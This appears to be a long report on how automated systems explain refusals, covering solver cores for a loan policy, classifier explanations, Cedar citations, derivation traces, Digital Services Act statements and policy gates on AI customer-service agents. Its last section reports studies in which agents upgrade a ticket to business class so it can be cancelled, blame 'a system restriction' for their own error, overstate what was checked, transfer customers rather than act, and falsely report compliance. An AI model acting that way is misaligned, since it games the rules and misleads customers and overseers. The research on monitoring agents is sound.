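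Ijima and Yawata (2026), in *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration*, note that listing every minimal core is infeasible in many practical cases, so programs usually output cores one by one. Such a program picks a subset that it has not yet explored. If the subset is contradictory, the program shrinks it to a minimal core. If not, the program adds statements until any further one would cause a contradiction, and the statements left out form a correction set. Ijima and Yawata trained a neural network to choose which statements to remove or add, and it found more cores with the same number of solver checks. An older program, CAMUS, uses the duality more directly. It first computes all the correction sets and then derives the cores as their hitting sets, according to *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017). If a program stops early, any cores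 it has found are genuine, but the list may be incomplete.

If a lender decides to send only the shortest reason, finding it is harder in the worst case than finding a minimal one. *Using Small MUSes to Explain How to Solve Pen and Paper Puzzles* (2021) places finding a smallest core at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a ranking of problems by difficulty. A solver ordinarily checks whether some values make the statements true. Finding a smallest core means checking whether there is some set of, say, three statements that no values can make true together, which puts one search inside another. Checking that a given core is minimal is easier, because it takes one "unsat" answer for the whole core and one "sat" answer for each statement removed in turn. If an applicant asks whether a particular rule counted against her at all, that may also be hard to answer. *QBF as an Alternative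 to Courcelle's Theorem* (2018) reports that deciding whether a statement belongs to any minimal core is complete for the same level.

These are worst cases, and most lending policies are far from them. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization (extended algorithms and examples)* (2023) describes a common method that alternates between finding hitting sets and correction sets. On the loan, with the rules and approval fixed, it might begin with the correction set {F1, F2, F3} and try a smallest hitting set, such as {F3}. F3 alone causes no contradiction, since there might be a co-signer, so the method then finds the other correction set, {F1, F2, F4}. A smallest set that hits both is {F1}. The solver returns "unsat" for F1 with the rules and approval, so the search ends. Finding a smallest hitting set can also be slow, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within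 Reactive Systems* (2023) says that modern optimization solvers can do it in practice.

Core size is a questionable basis for choosing a reason. Sending the shortest core would hide the job rule from this applicant merely because R3's exception adds a fact to its core. It also wouldn't settle the choice between the debt and score cores, which are the same size. *Simple minimally unsatisfiable subsets of 2-CNFs* (2026) makes the related mathematical point that a core can be very long and still have a very simple structure. A chain of twenty easy steps may be easier to follow than three statements full of exceptions.

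### How large each change has to be

The correction set {F1, F2, F3} shows the applicant which facts have to change, but not by how much. The set would be the same whether her credit score were 619 or 300.

The simplest optimization problem, MaxSAT, is to find values that make as many statements true as possible. The statements that remain false form a smallest correction set, a concept that *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) defines. Both of the applicant's correction sets have three members, so MaxSAT, which only counts statements, cannot distinguish them. Weighting each statement can, but the weight on F2 is the same whether the gap is one point or 320.

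To measure the changes themselves, the designer lets the solver choose new values and adds up their costs. Let *d* be the new debt percentage, *s* the new score and *m* the new number of months in the job, and let *c* be 1 if the applicant finds a co-signer and 0 if not. The solver then keeps the rules and the approval in force and minimizes

*w*₁(48 − *d*) + *w*₂(*s* − 605) + *w*₃(*m* − 8) + *w*₄*c*

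The rules require *d* to fall by 5 points and *s* to rise by 15. They also require either four more months in the job or a co-signer. The lowest weighted total is therefore 5*w*₁ + 15*w*₂ plus the smaller of 4*w*₃ and *w*₄. If a month of waiting has a weight of 1 and a co-signer has a weight of 3, the solver recommends finding a co-signer. If the co-signer has a weight of 6 instead, it recommends waiting.

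The lender's policy doesn't determine these weights. They depend on what is difficult for this applicant, and the lender doesn't know, for example, whether she has a sister willing to sign. The sum also treats the changes as independent, although paying off debt takes months, and those months also count towards R3. Showing her both correction sets, with the amounts, would let her decide for herself.

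A ranking can replace weights. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, used cores to find which of a language model's answers to related questions contradicted one another. Their system then preferred the repair that withdrew the fewest earlier answers. The share of question sets with consistent answers rose from 56% to 94%. Revising the latest answer first is convenient, but it may keep an earlier answer that was wrong.

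### Using a solver on a scoring model

A solver can also work on a trained classifier, which many lenders use instead of written rules. Someone first translates the classifier into formulas, which is possible for decision trees, large collections of trees and some neural networks. The solver receives these formulas, the applicant's data and a statement that the output differs from the one she got. Together, these are unsatisfiable, because the classifier gives only one output for her data. If the classifier and the statement about the output are fixed as background, the cores and correction sets consist only of her features, meaning items of data such as income or age.

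A minimal core is then an abductive explanation, a minimal set of features whose values are enough for the output, whatever the values of the others. A correction set is a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of features that could change the output if they took other values. In symbols, let *v* be the applicant's data, κ the classifier and κ(*v*) = *c* her result:

- A set α is enough for the output if κ(*x*) = *c* for every *x* that agrees with *v* on α. It is an abductive explanation if no smaller part of it is enough.
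- A set β can change the output if κ(*x*) ≠ *c* for some *x* that agrees with *v* on everything outside β. It is a contrastive explanation if no smaller part of it can.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with three yes-or-no features that fits a small loan well. Suppose the classifier approves anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both a job and savings. An applicant has a job but no savings and no guarantor, so she is refused. The only abductive explanation is that she has neither savings nor a guarantor, which would lead to refusal with or without the job. There are two contrastive explanations, savings and a guarantor, because changing either one alone could change the result.

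A change that could reverse the refusal may not do so. If the applicant builds up savings but loses her job in the meantime, the classifier will refuse her again. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore define a counterfactual explanation that guarantees the new result by specifying the features to change, their new values and the features that must stay the same. An explanation based on savings would require her to keep her job, while one based on a guarantor needs no condition because the classifier approves anyone who has a guarantor. They found that such explanations were practical to compute for collections of decision trees and for neural networks, and generally required no more changes than those from popular methods that guarantee the result only for a single altered case.

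The guarantee is about the classifier's behavior, so unless someone adds constraints, it covers combinations of values that no person could have, such as 30 years of employment at age 20. The formulas describe a trained model rather than a policy, so an abductive explanation shows why the model produced an output, but not whether that output was justified.

The number of explanations varies a great deal with the data. In their 2020 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues listed every explanation for every person in several public datasets, using models made of 50 small decision trees per class. In the Lending dataset, people had an average of 1.8 abductive and 2.0 contrastive explanations. In German Credit, which covers 1,000 borrowers, the averages were 59.2 and 66.8, and finding them all took 16.9 seconds per person. Abductive explanations tended to be longer than contrastive ones, unlike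 in the rule-based loan, where one fact is enough for a refusal and three have to change to reverse it.

### Who chooses the reason

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that having many possible explanations for one decision is dangerous when the two sides have opposing interests. A bank that refuses a loan may expect the applicant to use its explanation against it. If dozens of explanations are equally defensible, the bank can choose the one that is hardest to challenge, and nobody outside the bank can show that it chose wrongly.

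Their evidence concerns explanations of complex classifiers. On the German Credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. The provider can also influence the explanation by choosing the method, the definition of a small change, the comparison data and the model itself. When they replaced a tree-based model with logistic regression, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations for a typical person still worked, even though both models reached the same decision about that person. They conclude that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for its output, so an examiner has no standard for judging one explanation more correct than another.

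A solver running on written rules avoids part of this problem. The loan refusal has three minimal cores, and anyone with the rules and the file can verify each one and confirm that there are no others. Bordt and colleagues expected simple, interpretable models to escape much of their criticism, but they knew of no research that had tested such models in adversarial settings.

The loan example suggests that their caution was right, because the lender can mislead with true statements. Suppose the lender suspects that R3 disadvantages people returning from parental leave and would rather not draw attention to the rule. It only has to put R3 first in the deletion order. The solver then drops R3 whenever the applicant also fails another rule, and the letter cites her debt or credit score. Every letter would be accurate and come with a proof, yet most people with grounds to challenge R3 might never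 learn that they had failed it.

One option is to give the applicant all the cores. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) calls being able to list every explanation a hallmark of formal methods. This is clearly the best option for the loan, since three short reasons fit easily into a letter. It works less well for German Credit, where a borrower would receive about 59 abductive explanations, and it fails for the applicant with 252 cores. In such cases the lender could give the applicant a summary, such as every fact that appears in at least one core, and keep the full list for a regulator or court.

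The other reply is to fix the selection rule in advance and publish it. CPMpy's QuickXplain function already takes a declared order of preference, so a lender could publish its order and an auditor could rerun the case to confirm that the letter followed it. This would stop the lender from picking a reason to suit each applicant. The lender could still choose an order that hides R3, but people could at least see where R3 ranked and ask why.

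Bordt and colleagues also object that an examiner with enough access to check explanations would do better to test the decisions directly. That is good advice for a regulator looking for discrimination, who can submit thousands of invented applicants and compare the results. It doesn't help an applicant who has one refusal letter and no access to the system, but she can check a core against her own payslips and the lender's published rules.

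Both replies also depend on how the lender divides its policy and files into statements. If it writes the three rules as a single statement and the applicant's whole file as another, the loan has only one minimal core, made up of the policy, the file and the approval. The lender could then publish every core and reveal nothing about debt, credit score or time in the job.

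## Citing the rule and showing the steps

A solver explains a refusal by finding statements that conflict. Software can also give a policy citation, which names the rule or clause it applied, as the rule identifiers in Amazon's checks do. Or it can give a derivation trace, which records how rules and facts led to the result.

### What Cedar returns with a refusal

Cedar, AWS's language for access permissions, has two kinds of policy. A permit policy allows an action under certain conditions, and a forbid policy prohibits it. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain that the software allows a request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does, and denies all others. They proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, that the design has these properties.

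Cedar returns each decision with the identifiers of the "determining" policies. For an approval, these are the permits that applied, and for a denial, the forbids that applied. If no policy applied, the list is empty, according to the *Struct Diagnostics* page of Cedar's code documentation. A person denied only because no permit covers the request therefore receives no citation.

How often that happens depends on how the policy is written. The lender with three rules could put them all in one permit that applies only if the applicant passes every rule. It could also permit every approval and add three forbids, one for each way to fail. The two versions make the same decisions on complete files. But for the applicant who fails all three rules, the first version returns an empty list and the second returns all three forbids. The list of three forbids is more informative than a single minimal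 core, and nobody has to choose an order for testing the rules.

When a forbid policy applies, Cedar lists only forbid policies as reasons for the denial, even if no permit policy covers the request either. Someone who fixes what triggered the forbid and tries again could then get a second denial with no reason listed.

Missing data causes another problem, because Cedar skips any policy that produces an error and decides as if it did not exist, according to comments in its source code. Suppose an applicant has no credit score on file but otherwise qualifies. In the lender's first version, Cedar skips the only permit policy and denies the loan with an empty list of reasons, although a separate list of errors names the policy. In the second version, it skips the credit-score forbid policy and approves the loan. Cedar's validator can catch this mistake in advance if the lender runs it and has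 declared the score optional.

An identifier such as "policy 17" also means little to an applicant who cannot trace it to the written policy. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that keeps this link. It tags every sentence of the source document, and a language model translates the requirements one condition at a time. Each condition keeps the tag of its source sentence, and a reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves it. On 200 cases with reference policies, the finished policy was equivalent to the reference in 89.0%, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

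The example document includes the sentence "Requests not described here are denied." A company could cite that sentence when Cedar returns an empty list. If a document has no such sentence, AUTOCEDAR prompts the reviewer to say whether the document's list of allowed cases is complete. Without the reviewer's answer, a denial may rest only on Cedar's default rather than on anything the company decided.

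### Derivation traces

In logic programming, a programmer writes facts and if-then rules, and the system answers questions by combining them. s(CASP), one such system, starts from the question and works back to the facts. The steps of a successful proof form a justification tree. *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) was written with legal and health advice programs in mind, and cites the GDPR as a reason to make such programs explain their answers.

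In one of their examples, Peter is a short-sighted student who likes sports and is afraid to touch his eyes. The program recommends a lens implant. According to the tree, Peter needs some kind of corrective lens because he is short-sighted and laser surgery is not an option. Surgery is not an option because he is short of money, and he is short of money because he is a student whose parents are not rich. Sports rule out glasses, and his fear of touching his eyes rules out contact lenses.

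Peter's file contains nothing about his parents. Under default negation, s(CASP) treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it, so "his parents are not rich" means only that nobody recorded that they are. The language has a separate form of negation for cases with explicit evidence that something is false. A lender that used both could distinguish an applicant who confirmed that she has no co-signer from one whose file doesn't mention a co-signer, and who might only need to send in a form.

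Like a minimal core, a justification tree can leave out other grounds for a decision. The program had two grounds for ruling out laser surgery for Peter, but it gave only the one about money because the proof needs only one. Arias and colleagues suggest offering the full set as an option, since finding it takes more computation. The programmer can also choose which steps the tree displays, so an organization could omit an awkward step.

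*Catala* (2021) introduced a programming language for statutes. Statutes often state a general rule and add exceptions elsewhere, and Catala uses a logic in which exceptions take priority over the general rule. The automatic translation of the Ryanair policy contradicted itself about passengers denied boarding. In Catala, a programmer could write the rule for those passengers as an exception, and a trace of the refund would lead to that exception. Catala code can follow the structure of the law closely enough for a lawyer to compare the two.

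That comparison has found errors. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* reports that the Catala version of French family benefits matched the official simulator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another program for calculating benefits. Later work on French housing benefits used legal analysis and interviews, rather than comparing results, to uncover small choices of interpretation. A trace would probably present such a choice as an ordinary step, so a claimant would have no reason to question it.

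Some steps may not come from formal rules. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) models Dutch insolvency law on reversing transactions that harmed creditors. People wrote its Catala code by hand, but a language model supplies the inputs, including judgments about vague legal concepts, and can write explanations based on past cases. Someone may dispute one of those inputs even if every Catala step is correct.

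### One refusal, explained three ways

Suppose an applicant fails only the lender's debt rule, R1. The lender could give her any of these reasons:

| Type of reason | What the lender tells her | What she can contest |
|---|---|---|
| Bare citation | Refused under R1, the debt limit | Whether R1 applies to this loan, and whether the rule is lawful |
| Citation with the decisive fact | Refused under R1 because debt payments are 48% of income and the limit is 43% | The 48% figure as well |
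| Full trace | The same, plus the calculation: payments of $1,920 (mortgage $1,300, car loan $370, student loan $250, from a credit report) divided by income of $4,000 (salary, from a payslip; no other income on file) | Each amount, its source and anything missing as well |

If she paid off the car loan last month, the correct figure is about 39% and she passes. She couldn't detect the mistake from the bare citation. (US credit rules treat a reference to internal policy as insufficient in any case.) The 48% figure might make her suspicious, but she would need the trace to see that the lender used an old credit report. The trace would also help if she earned $500 a month from a second job, which would bring the figure down to 42.7%. She would see "no other income on file" and know what to send.

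A trace can also show that the software misapplied a rule. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) constructs a complete and truthful record of a wrong decision about a clinical-trial registry. Under the rule, a change counted as material only if it came after enrolment began. The record showed an anticipated start date later than the change, but the system had still marked the change as material. The record passed all four of Brandes's automated checks, which did not apply the rule, but a reader who followed the steps could find the error.

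A full trace of a long tax calculation could run to many pages, and it may contain personal data about others, such as a co-signer. If the applicant's objection is that 43% is an unreasonable limit, the trace helps her no more than the bare citation does. For most refusals under a simple rule, it seems best for the letter to give the citation and the decisive fact, as long as the applicant can get the trace on request.

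### Turning formal output into prose

Few applicants could read a justification tree or a list of formulas, so software has to turn them into sentences. The simplest way is to fill in a template, such as "Your debt payments are [x]% of your income, and our limit is [y]%", with values from the check. s(CASP) has generic templates, and programmers can add their own. The same templates can translate the program itself, so that an expert who does not code can read the rules.

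Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, describe templates as faithful by construction but inflexible, since someone must write a new one for each kind of result. Templates are faithful, however, only if their wording matches the formula. A template that described the lender's 12-month rule as "stable employment" would mislead the nurse who recently changed jobs, even if the software filled it in correctly.

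A language model can write more flexibly, but it may add things, as the airline agent did when it invented a restriction on travel insurance. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at J.P. Morgan, developed a way to detect such additions. One small neural network turns a formal certificate into prose. A second network sees only the prose and tries to rebuild the certificate. A conventional program then compares the facts in the original certificate, *C*, with those in the rebuilt one, *C′*:

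- soundness = facts in both *C* and *C′* ÷ facts in *C′*
- completeness = facts in both *C* and *C′* ÷ facts in *C*

Suppose a certificate contains three failed loan rules, and the second network correctly extracts the reasons given in the letter. If the letter mentions only the debt rule, soundness is 1 and completeness is 1/3. If it mentions all three rules but adds a bankruptcy that is not in the certificate, completeness is 1 and soundness is 3/4.

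The method was tested on 420 certificates about financial compliance processes, such as a proof that a process can or cannot reach a certain state. The prose passed the soundness check for 90.0% of them, compared with 76.1% for the best of 16 pairings of large language models. The small networks also ran about 860 times faster than the full set of language models and needed no outside service, which matters to a bank with confidential files.

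The networks reached 90.0% by using different methods of generating text for different certificates. With a single method, they reached only 61.7%. The system chose among the methods partly by using the same check that produced the scores. That check measures whether a second network can recover the facts, and this network was trained together with the one that wrote the prose. A person might still misread a sentence that the second network interprets correctly. The second network also wrongly rejected 3.6% of faithful explanations.

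Still, the check needs no human-written reference text, so a company could run it on every letter before sending it and use a template whenever a letter fails. That would be a sensible safeguard against invented grounds, but it would do less about omissions, because Rodriguez and colleagues require soundness everywhere but treat completeness as an editorial choice that depends on the reader. A refusal letter may therefore omit the ground that the applicant could have challenged.

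### Billions of citations under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to cite rules in a very large number of decisions. When a platform removes a post, reduces its visibility or suspends an account for breaching its terms, Article 17 requires it to give the user "a reference to the contractual ground relied on" and to explain why it considers the content incompatible with that ground. The platform must also tell the user what facts it considered, whether it used automated means, and how to seek redress.

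Platforms send copies of these statements, without personal data, to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion of them on 16 November 2026, according to Brandes. *Trading nuance for scale*, which analysed 439 million statements from eight large platforms, suggests that most concern automated decisions. *Automated Transparency* (2024) estimates that over 99.8% rely on the platform's own terms rather than on a law, as cited in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026).

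The statements are highly repetitive. Esser and Spanakis (2025), in *Linking Transparency and Accountability*, collected about 1.2 billion from TikTok and found that a single text accounted for over 36% of them and ten texts for over 85%. Repetition can be appropriate, since people who break the same rule should get the same citation, but these texts often do not make clear which rule was broken. Two legal research assistants rated the clarity of 100 statements and matched each to the best of 124 passages from TikTok's policies. Their agreement averaged 0.243, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best search method ranked the reference passage first 71% of the time. TikTok could have removed this guesswork by publishing the rule's identifier when it made each decision.

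In 98% of their ratings, the assistants also found no clear information about redress. Brandes points out that the database has no field for this information, so the ratings are weak evidence of what users receive.

Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms, including Reddit, Airbnb and Pinterest. In 18, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, and on a stricter reading the count was 24. The one exception cited the rule and gave the decisive fact in a single sentence, saying that a browser extension requested two named permissions it did not use. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding. The sample is tiny and 23 of the statements came from one day, so it shows what such statements can look like but not how common each fault is.

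One platform had filled in the required field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Automated format checks are bad at catching this kind of omission. When Brandes damaged some synthetic records, a standard format check rejected all 51 that lacked a required section but none of the 60 with an emptied field.

The database's categories may encourage vague reasons. Ranucci and colleagues note that its catch-all category for breaches of a platform's terms includes nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories. Any breach of a specific prohibition is also a breach of the terms, so a platform can choose between two true descriptions without guidance on which to use. Article 17 requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" but sets no benchmark. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) also blame the database's design, concluding in *Big data,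 small answers* that the database lacks key data for scrutinizing decisions.

A precise citation could still be unfaithful. Ranucci and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wagner and colleagues in which written terms accounted for only a fraction of one platform's removals. If moderators remove a post under an unwritten rule and the platform then cites a written one, the citation is a post-hoc reason.

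### Mekić v X

In a case against X, formerly Twitter, the Court of Amsterdam (2024) considered what Article 17 requires. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) identifies the user who brought the case as Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist. Leerssen knew of no earlier ruling on the Article 17 duty. In October 2023 Mekić shared a news story about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child sexual abuse material. In response to the post, X's automated system restricted his whole account. His posts stopped appearing in search results and in the timelines of people who did not follow him. He learned of this from other users.

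X argued that three messages to Mekić had met its duty. In the first, on 15 October, X thanked him for his email and referred him to the Help Center. The court found none of the required information in it. In the second, dated 14 November, X explained that it has automated mechanisms to detect posts that may involve child sexual exploitation and that it may limit their reach. X could not show that he had received this message, and the court considered it far too general anyway. The message described a type of rule but did not identify the post.

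The third message, in January 2024, was the first to identify the post. X added that it had investigated, found no violation and lifted the restriction. The court held that this message was also incomplete, because it gave no information about redress and did not describe the extent of the restriction. Still, Mekić had most needed to know which post was involved. If X had told him in October, he could have replied at once that he was sharing a news story. X also objected to the burden of sending such messages, given the number of posts on its platform, but the court answered that large platforms have greater duties of transparency.

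A policy citation and a trace could have supplied the rule and the post automatically, but somebody would have had to add the information about redress to the letter. The trace might also have ended with a detection system's finding that the post was suspicious, with no further steps for Mekić to examine.

The court found a breach of Article 17 but declined to issue a formal declaration, because Mekić by then knew the reason and had claimed no harm from the breach. It awarded him $1.87, the value of the paid service he had lost, for breach of contract. X had relied on terms that let it suspend paid services "at any time and for any reason". A platform could cite that clause accurately for every restriction it imposed. The court held that the clause was unfair under EU consumer law and that X could not rely on it.

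## What a gate's reason says about an AI agent's conduct

A gate usually checks only the action an AI agent proposes. By then the agent has decided what to look up and what to propose, and afterwards it decides what to tell the customer. A mistake at any of these points can cause a refusal, so the gate's reason may be correct and still leave out what went wrong.

### A cancellation and a missing lookup

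τ²-bench is a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. Its airline policy, which *NOMOS* reproduces in part, lets customers cancel if they have not flown any part of the trip and at least one of four grounds applies:

- the customer booked within the last 24 hours
- the airline cancelled the flight
- the ticket is in business class
- the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling

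Suppose a customer booked an economy ticket 30 hours ago, has since fallen ill, and has insurance that covers illness. The agent opens the reservation and checks the flight's status, but it never opens the separate record where the airline keeps insurance details. It proposes to cancel, the gate blocks the cancellation, and the agent tells the customer that the fare rules don't allow it.

Whether a gate would block this depends on how it handles missing facts. If the formulas leave the insurance open, the solver can assume that she has it, and the gate allows the cancellation. To block it, the gate has to treat any ground that nobody has established as absent. The unsat core then contains the cancellation rule, the proposed cancellation and four facts:

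- 30 hours have passed since booking
- the airline has not cancelled the flight
- the ticket is in economy class
- the customer has no insurance

The core is minimal, and the proof does not distinguish among its facts. But the agent looked up the time, the flight and the class, while the software only assumed that there was no insurance. That missing lookup caused the refusal. The gate applied a real rule as designed, and would have allowed the cancellation under the same rule if the agent had also looked up the insurance.

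| Step | What happened | What the gate's reason covers |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer asks to cancel because she is ill | Nothing |
| Lookups | The agent checks the reservation and the flight, but not the insurance | The values the gate used, but not the missing lookup |
| Proposed action | The agent proposes to cancel | The action, but not why the agent chose it |
| Gate check | The gate finds no established ground | The whole step |
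| Block | The cancellation does not go through | The whole step |
| Message | The agent tells the customer that the fare rules don't allow it | Nothing |

The agent also claimed more in its message than the gate had established. The gate had no evidence of a valid ground, but the agent told the customer that no valid ground existed. If it had told her that nobody had checked for insurance, she could have sent her policy number.

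### How four gates would handle the cancellation

In *NOMOS*, a language model proposes rules based on the written policy, and an ordinary program checks whether each rule can work. The program repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 13% of the 53 for a retailer. One retail candidate blocked every tool until the agent had confirmed the customer's identity. That included the tools for confirming it, so the agent could never have used any tool. After the program also merged duplicates and dropped candidates that appeared too rarely, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

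The gate takes facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so an agent cannot get an action through by claiming that the customer agreed. When the gate blocks an action, it sends the agent the rule's identifier and the policy sentence the rule is based on. The gate cut the share of executed changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. These figures come from a separate, hand-written set of rules, so they are better evidence than the gate's own log. With the gate, the airline agent made 116 changes instead of 353 but completed more of its tasks (47.6% against 39.2%).

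This gate would probably let the ill customer cancel, because the cancellation rule is a prohibition, which allows an action when the fact it needs is missing. The gate's other kind of rule, a precondition, would block the action in that case. The result is right for her, but an uninsured customer might be able to cancel in the same way.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested gates that read the airline's database themselves. Without gates, 78% of a GPT-4o mini agent's failures were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error. Four hand-written gates raised the agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the paper did not replicate that test.

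Their cancellation gate checks the insurance even if the agent has not, so the ill customer's request would go through. They compared this gate's 161 blocks with the benchmark's own solutions, and all were correct. Only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks were correct, so even an accurate log of that gate would have contained 40 bad reasons. If several gates would reject an action, the agent receives only the first one's reason, so the order of the gates matters, as it did for the lender's three rules.

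A database may not show why a customer wants to cancel or whether she agreed to a change. In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) counted 43 requirements in the airline policy, 29 of which depended on the conversation or an earlier lookup. Their gate is a second language model that reads the whole conversation. It marks each requirement as met or not met, allows or blocks the action, and gives the agent instructions for what to do next.

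The share of airline tasks that the agent got right in all four attempts rose from 46% to 58% with GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from one version of the gate, the agent succeeded in none of the 104 runs that required a change.

The gate's instructions count a required check as unmet if it never took place, so the gate could tell the agent to look up the ill customer's insurance. That reason would be the most useful to the customer because it identifies the actual mistake. But it is also text from a language model, and the requirement it lists as unmet may not be what led the gate to block.

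In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan before it uses any tool. The verification program Dafny tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the policy, and the agent revises the plan if the proof fails. Because the agent may depart from its plan, a monitor also checks each action before it takes effect. There were no violations across 207 tasks with four models, but the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation, so the design nearly guarantees this result. The completion rate is more informative. With this design, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% under the best rival method.

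Their monitor is the closest of the four to the gate in the example, because it blocks a cancellation unless an earlier step has established one of the grounds. In their version, the reservation record includes insurance, so one lookup settles that ground. But the time since booking and the flight's status each need a separate check, and if the agent skips one, an eligible customer could be refused. If a rule requires one particular check, the monitor's message to the agent can name it. When any of four grounds would be enough, it is less obvious which missing check to name.

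### Refusals without a proposed action

If the agent refuses without proposing an action, the gate has nothing to check. He and colleagues describe a retail task in which a customer asked Claude Opus 4.6, running without a gate, to exchange an item. The agent made 11 lookups, identified the product and then transferred her to a human. Across the retail tasks that needed a change, it attempted the expected change in only 57% and transferred the customer in 23 tasks. Since the exchange was the expected action, no policy clause would explain why she didn't get it.

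The airline's agent could likewise tell the ill customer that economy tickets are never refundable and propose nothing. The gate in *NOMOS* covers tool calls but not text, and the one built by Kang and colleagues does not separately check lookups or spoken promises. If she later asked for a reason, the airline could run its rules on her case, but that reason would be post hoc.

A plan can partly fill this gap. In one example from He and colleagues, the plan ends in "not permitted" if more than 24 hours have passed since booking. A log could show that the agent took this path because 26 hours had passed, which would be a faithful reason for the refusal even though the agent proposed no action. The refusal might still be wrong, because the cancellation rules, like the refund rule, never require the agent to act. A plan that refused every customer would satisfy them.

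### Choices among permitted actions

Often the policy permits several actions, and the gate's record doesn't show why the agent picked one of them. In an airline run without a gate, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, because the policy lets business customers cancel. The benchmark gave the run full credit, but He et al. consider the upgrade a workaround that the policy does not permit. However, their own cancellation rule requires only a lookup that shows business class, so upgrading the reservation and then looking it up again would seem to satisfy it.

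Suppose an agent offers this upgrade to one customer but refuses another with the same ticket without offering it. The gate's records could be accurate in both cases without explaining why the agent treated the customers differently. If the agent made the offer more often to people who wrote fluent English, someone would have to compare many conversations to notice.

The agent also chooses what to do after a block. *NOMOS* reports a conversation in which a customer confirmed a booking, but the first attempt failed because of a data-format error. The agent tried again without asking, and the gate blocked it because each confirmation covers only one attempt. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm again. Instead, it blamed "a system restriction" and transferred the case to a human, citing the gate's rule. The rule explains the block, but the customer went without the booking because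 of the formatting error and the agent's failure to ask for another confirmation.

Some blocks come from a plan that a language model wrote, not from the policy. He and colleagues offer a strict mode that allows only the actions in the plan. In this mode, the software would block a harmless lookup of a customer's second reservation, even though the lookup breaks no policy rule. Citing the airline's policy as the reason for that block would be wrong.

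### Facts the agent did not collect

Missing lookups are common even when the agent gets the right result. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which describes a different system from PolicyGuard, examined successful runs on τ²-bench. Without a gate, agents skipped at least one required lookup before 25.4% of their changes in airline runs and 47.6% in retail runs. On a similar measure, Kang and colleagues found rates of 33.8% for GPT 5.4 and 14.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on airline tasks. These figures cover actions that went through, so they don't show how often a missing lookup leads to a refusal.

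Some agents do search, but badly. Among the 25 cases that *AgentAbstain* (2026) examines closely, some agents gave up after a single search found nothing, and others used the wrong tool and presented its results as correct. A gate that relies on tool results could accept the empty search or the wrong tool's output as fact. If the ill customer's agent mistyped her name and found no insurance record, the log would show a lookup and a negative result, which looks more convincing than no lookup.

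An agent may not have read the policy it is supposed to follow. *CHI-Bench* (2026) tested agents on healthcare administration and measured how many of the relevant handbook policies they opened. Agents opened only 18.5% of these policies in runs that failed on policy compliance. They opened 66.4% in runs that failed because the agent made something up, so having the right text open did not guarantee that the agent would follow it.

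### The gate's record and the agent's own account

Despite these gaps, a gate's record is usually better evidence of why an action did not go through than the agent's explanation. A rule-based gate logs a check it actually ran, and anyone with the same rules and inputs can repeat the check. The agent's explanation is newly generated text that may not match what happened. In the tests on non-disclosure agreements, for example, models often misreported the solver's result.

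In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) found false reports in longer work too. They gave agents 65 office tasks under company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The best of 30 model configurations, which used Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in 36.2% of trials. Agents sometimes carried out a required check and then acted against its result, and some falsely reported that they had complied.

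These results concern what agents did, which can be checked against a log. An agent's account of why it did something is much harder to check. Researchers can plant an influence in a test and see whether the model mentions it, but an airline seldom knows what influenced a particular refusal. An agent might say that it refused a cancellation because of the 24-hour limit. The record supports this statement if the gate blocked the cancellation on that ground, but if the agent never proposed the cancellation, the airline has only the agent's statement as evidence.

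### What the log has to contain

A log can cover much more of the decision than the gate's reason does. He and colleagues record every tool call with its inputs and result, and track which earlier results supplied each input. To account for a whole refusal, a log would also need other details. At a minimum, it should contain:

- the customer's request and the facts that the software took from it
- every lookup, including failed ones, with its inputs, result and time
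- for each ground in the rule, whether a lookup confirmed it, a lookup ruled it out, or nobody checked
- every proposed action, including the blocked ones
- the version of the rules, every rule that the gate tested, the inputs it used and any errors
- what the agent did after a block, and the exact message it sent

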